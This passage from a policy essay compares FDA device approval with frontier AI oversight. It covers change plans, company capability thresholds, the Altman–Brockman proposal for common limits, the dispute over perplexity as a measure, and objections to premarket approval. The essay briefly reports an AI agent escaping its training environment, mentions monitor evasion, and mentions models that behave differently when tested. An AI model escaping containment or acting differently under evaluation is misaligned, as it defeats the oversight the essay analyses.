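A boundary on change is also hard to set for general-purpose models. The FDA asks a company to describe a change and its expected effect beforehand, but developers often discover what such a model can do only after training it. Users find more abilities after release by giving the model new instructions or connecting it to other software, so the product can go outside its boundary without an update. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that define it), anyone can retrain it, but a change plan binds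 only the manufacturer.

A ban on some kinds of change must also define them clearly. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, considers proposals to pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process that produces better AI. Lorica, who is generally wary of new regulation, asks whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline would count. This question is a fair objection to a ban, but a weaker one to a rule that requires companies to run tests before using a model to develop its successor. Lorica finds such a rule more practical and asks who would set the criteria.

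A legislature could supply the other two elements, the power to refuse and penalties, but legislatures in the United States have supplied only part of them. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law, SB 53, comes closest to a change plan. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. As with an authorized plan, a company breaks the law if it departs from its own framework. But no regulator has to approve the framework first, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

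### Capability thresholds

Those frameworks grew out of policies that AI companies wrote for themselves. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones. Under each policy, the company names a dangerous ability, such as giving substantial help to someone building a biological weapon. It tests its models for that ability, and if a model has it or is close, the company is supposed to add safeguards before going further. These might include better protection against theft of the model, or filters that block dangerous requests.

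A threshold lets a company make any change until a test shows that the model has reached a named danger, whereas a change plan allows significant changes only if they are listed. Thresholds suit a product with open-ended uses much better, because nobody has to list everything the model may do. But they don't cover abilities that nobody named, so no threshold would have stopped the FDA's hypothetical heart monitor, which unexpectedly learned to predict instability.

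The companies also write and revise the thresholds, run most of the tests and decide whether the safeguards are good enough. Rost calls such voluntary commitments the weakest institutional design among six ways of governing AI, but also the one in use for the most capable systems. Rost acknowledges that six cases can't show whether oversight is weak because these systems are difficult to oversee or because the companies chose weak rules.

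On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed common limits for all companies on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. Under their proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the limits would evolve, and companies would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow.

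Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from its isolated training environment. They say the pause hurt OpenAI's competitive position.

They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of having no limits. That is harsh on a first proposal, but until someone specifies those details, the proposal doesn't restrict anybody.

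*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, assigns these jobs to government agencies and outside examiners. Agencies would define hazard levels for AI, as the Department of Energy does for nuclear facilities, and set safeguards for each level. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Independent examiners would work inside AI companies, as bank examiners do at large banks. The table compares who would set and enforce each kind of limit.

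| Limit | Who sets it | Who checks it | If a company crosses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change plan | The manufacturer proposes it and the FDA authorizes it | The manufacturer, and sometimes an FDA inspector later | The FDA can seek to seize the device or stop its sale |
| Company threshold policy | The company | Mostly the company | Usually nothing in law, though California can seek a penalty for breaking a published framework |
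| June 2026 federal order | Federal agencies design the tests | Federal agencies, if the company gives them access | Nothing, because the scheme is voluntary |
| Altman and Brockman's proposal | AI companies, by agreement | Not specified | Not specified |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Federal agencies | Independent examiners | Penalties for hiding known risks |

### The dispute over perplexity

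A shared limit needs a shared measure. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed eight days earlier. It measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before the later training that turns it into an assistant. The model reads the text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one, and gives a probability to each possible next token. For a text of *N* tokens:

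log-perplexity = −(1 ÷ N) × the sum of ln(probability given to each correct token)

A lower score is better. A model that always gave the correct token a 40% chance would score about 0.92, and one that always gave it 50% would score 0.69. Researchers also call this score pretraining loss.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that prediction is the source of most of a model's intelligence, and that developers mainly harness it with other methods. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities as models reach scores of about 0.68 to 0.70. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage, in which Pachocki admits not knowing what those abilities will be or whether anyone is testing for them. Under the proposal, developers would agree not to cross a first limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and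 monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

If a company stops whenever its models become much better at prediction in general, it doesn't have to name a danger in advance. This addresses the problem of unforeseen abilities, but the limit is only loosely connected to any particular danger.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and publishes Anthropic's own curve, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, the first is that loss misses gains from reinforcement learning, in which a company trains a model further by rewarding successful work, for example on science problems or code. The summary's other two are that companies can shift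 the number by changing how they train or test, and that a cap could push development toward reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

Some of OpenAI's models show how much the measure can miss. The capability index in the table is a score for overall ability.

| Model | Log-perplexity (approximate) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
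| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss as each other, while their index rose from 130 to 140. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), adds that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's score might have allowed nearly all the progress of those years.

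Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers the average for each token. Suppose two equally good models read the same passage and their logarithms add up to 900. If one company splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, its model scores 0.90. If the other splits it into 1,300, its model scores 0.69 and appears to have reached Pachocki's window. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would fix this, but not the problem that each company currently measures its models on its own private code.

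Under a cap, a company would benefit from a bad score. A device maker might be tempted to make its software look more accurate than it is, but that takes some effort. Making a model look worse at predicting text is probably much easier, for instance by testing it in a format that was rare in its training data, so an outside body would have to choose the text and run the test.

How much the shift toward reinforcement learning would weaken a cap can be partly measured. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compares models with published weights and estimates that capability at a fixed perplexity rises 52% as fast as it does at the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). If that holds for the leading companies, a cap could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov doubts that the estimate applies directly to them, and companies under a cap would presumably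 put more effort into methods the cap didn't restrict. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also points out that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways of training.

Kaplan's objections are strong against perplexity as the only yardstick, but Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so the two disagree less than it first appears. Kaplan would track several things, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to the dangers but harder to measure. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reached that conclusion about research abilities in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Perplexity may still be useful as a trigger for a company to run the more expensive tests,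 even if it makes a poor final limit.

### Objections to premarket approval itself

Even with a good measure, approval takes time, and AI is improving quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. A model would take about eleven months to pass through Pachocki's window at the old pace and about seven weeks at the new one. The FDA's median review time for AI devices in 2025 was 142 days. During a review of that length, log-perplexity would fall by about 0.06 at the new pace, three times the width of the window.

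Supporters of approval can reply that the delay is partly intended. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) reports a widespread feeling, when its study began in 2023, that the industry needed some friction. A regulator could also approve a limit and its tests in advance, as in a change plan, and review only the models that reach it. But delay can also do harm. Holding back a new model that is good at finding security flaws also keeps it from the people who would fix them, while a competitor in another country may release something similar anyway.

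Cost is easier to deal with. Clinical trials are a heavy burden for a small device company, but only a few rich companies train the most capable AI models, and a law can exempt smaller developers. California imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. An exemption based on size becomes less safe as training gets more efficient and smaller companies can build dangerous models.

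High costs can also protect established companies. Suspicion is reasonable when the head of a leading AI company proposes a limit for the whole industry, particularly one just beyond the company's own best model. The FDA's record with retinal software partly eases this concern, since three competitors followed IDx by the easier 510(k) route. They could use that route because their programs did much the same job as the first, whereas the maker of a model more capable than any before it would have no such predecessor to cite.

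Regulatory capture is a greater risk if the industry regulates itself. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes a possible agreement on a body like FINRA, the industry-funded organization that supervises US stockbrokers. Such a body could hire experts and change its rules faster than a federal agency. But the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees both FINRA and the brokers. Without a public agency overseeing the AI body and its members, the largest AI companies could write the rules for their competitors.

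The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that government officials could use an FDA for AI to punish companies they dislike, and that the danger is greater because people use AI to express themselves. Published criteria, deadlines, written reasons for decisions and appeals to a court would reduce this risk. So would limiting reviews to specific dangers, such as help with weapons, instead of the opinions in a model's output. These measures would not fully protect a company that depends on the government's goodwill in other ways, but that is a better argument for tight legal limits on the regulator than for having no regulator.

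The FDA also relies heavily on data that companies produce about their own products. A regulator of AI models would depend on companies even more, because the developer controls the model, the computers and often the tests. One remedy is to place outside evaluators inside the company. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams, so they can verify safety practices and report incidents. An examiner with that access could see failed tests, which a device maker under a change plan keeps in its own files. But Anthropic offered the access voluntarily, and a regulator would need a legal right to it at every company. Even then, as Rost warns, full access to a model's weights and training records doesn't solve the problem of a model that behaves differently when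 it detects a test.
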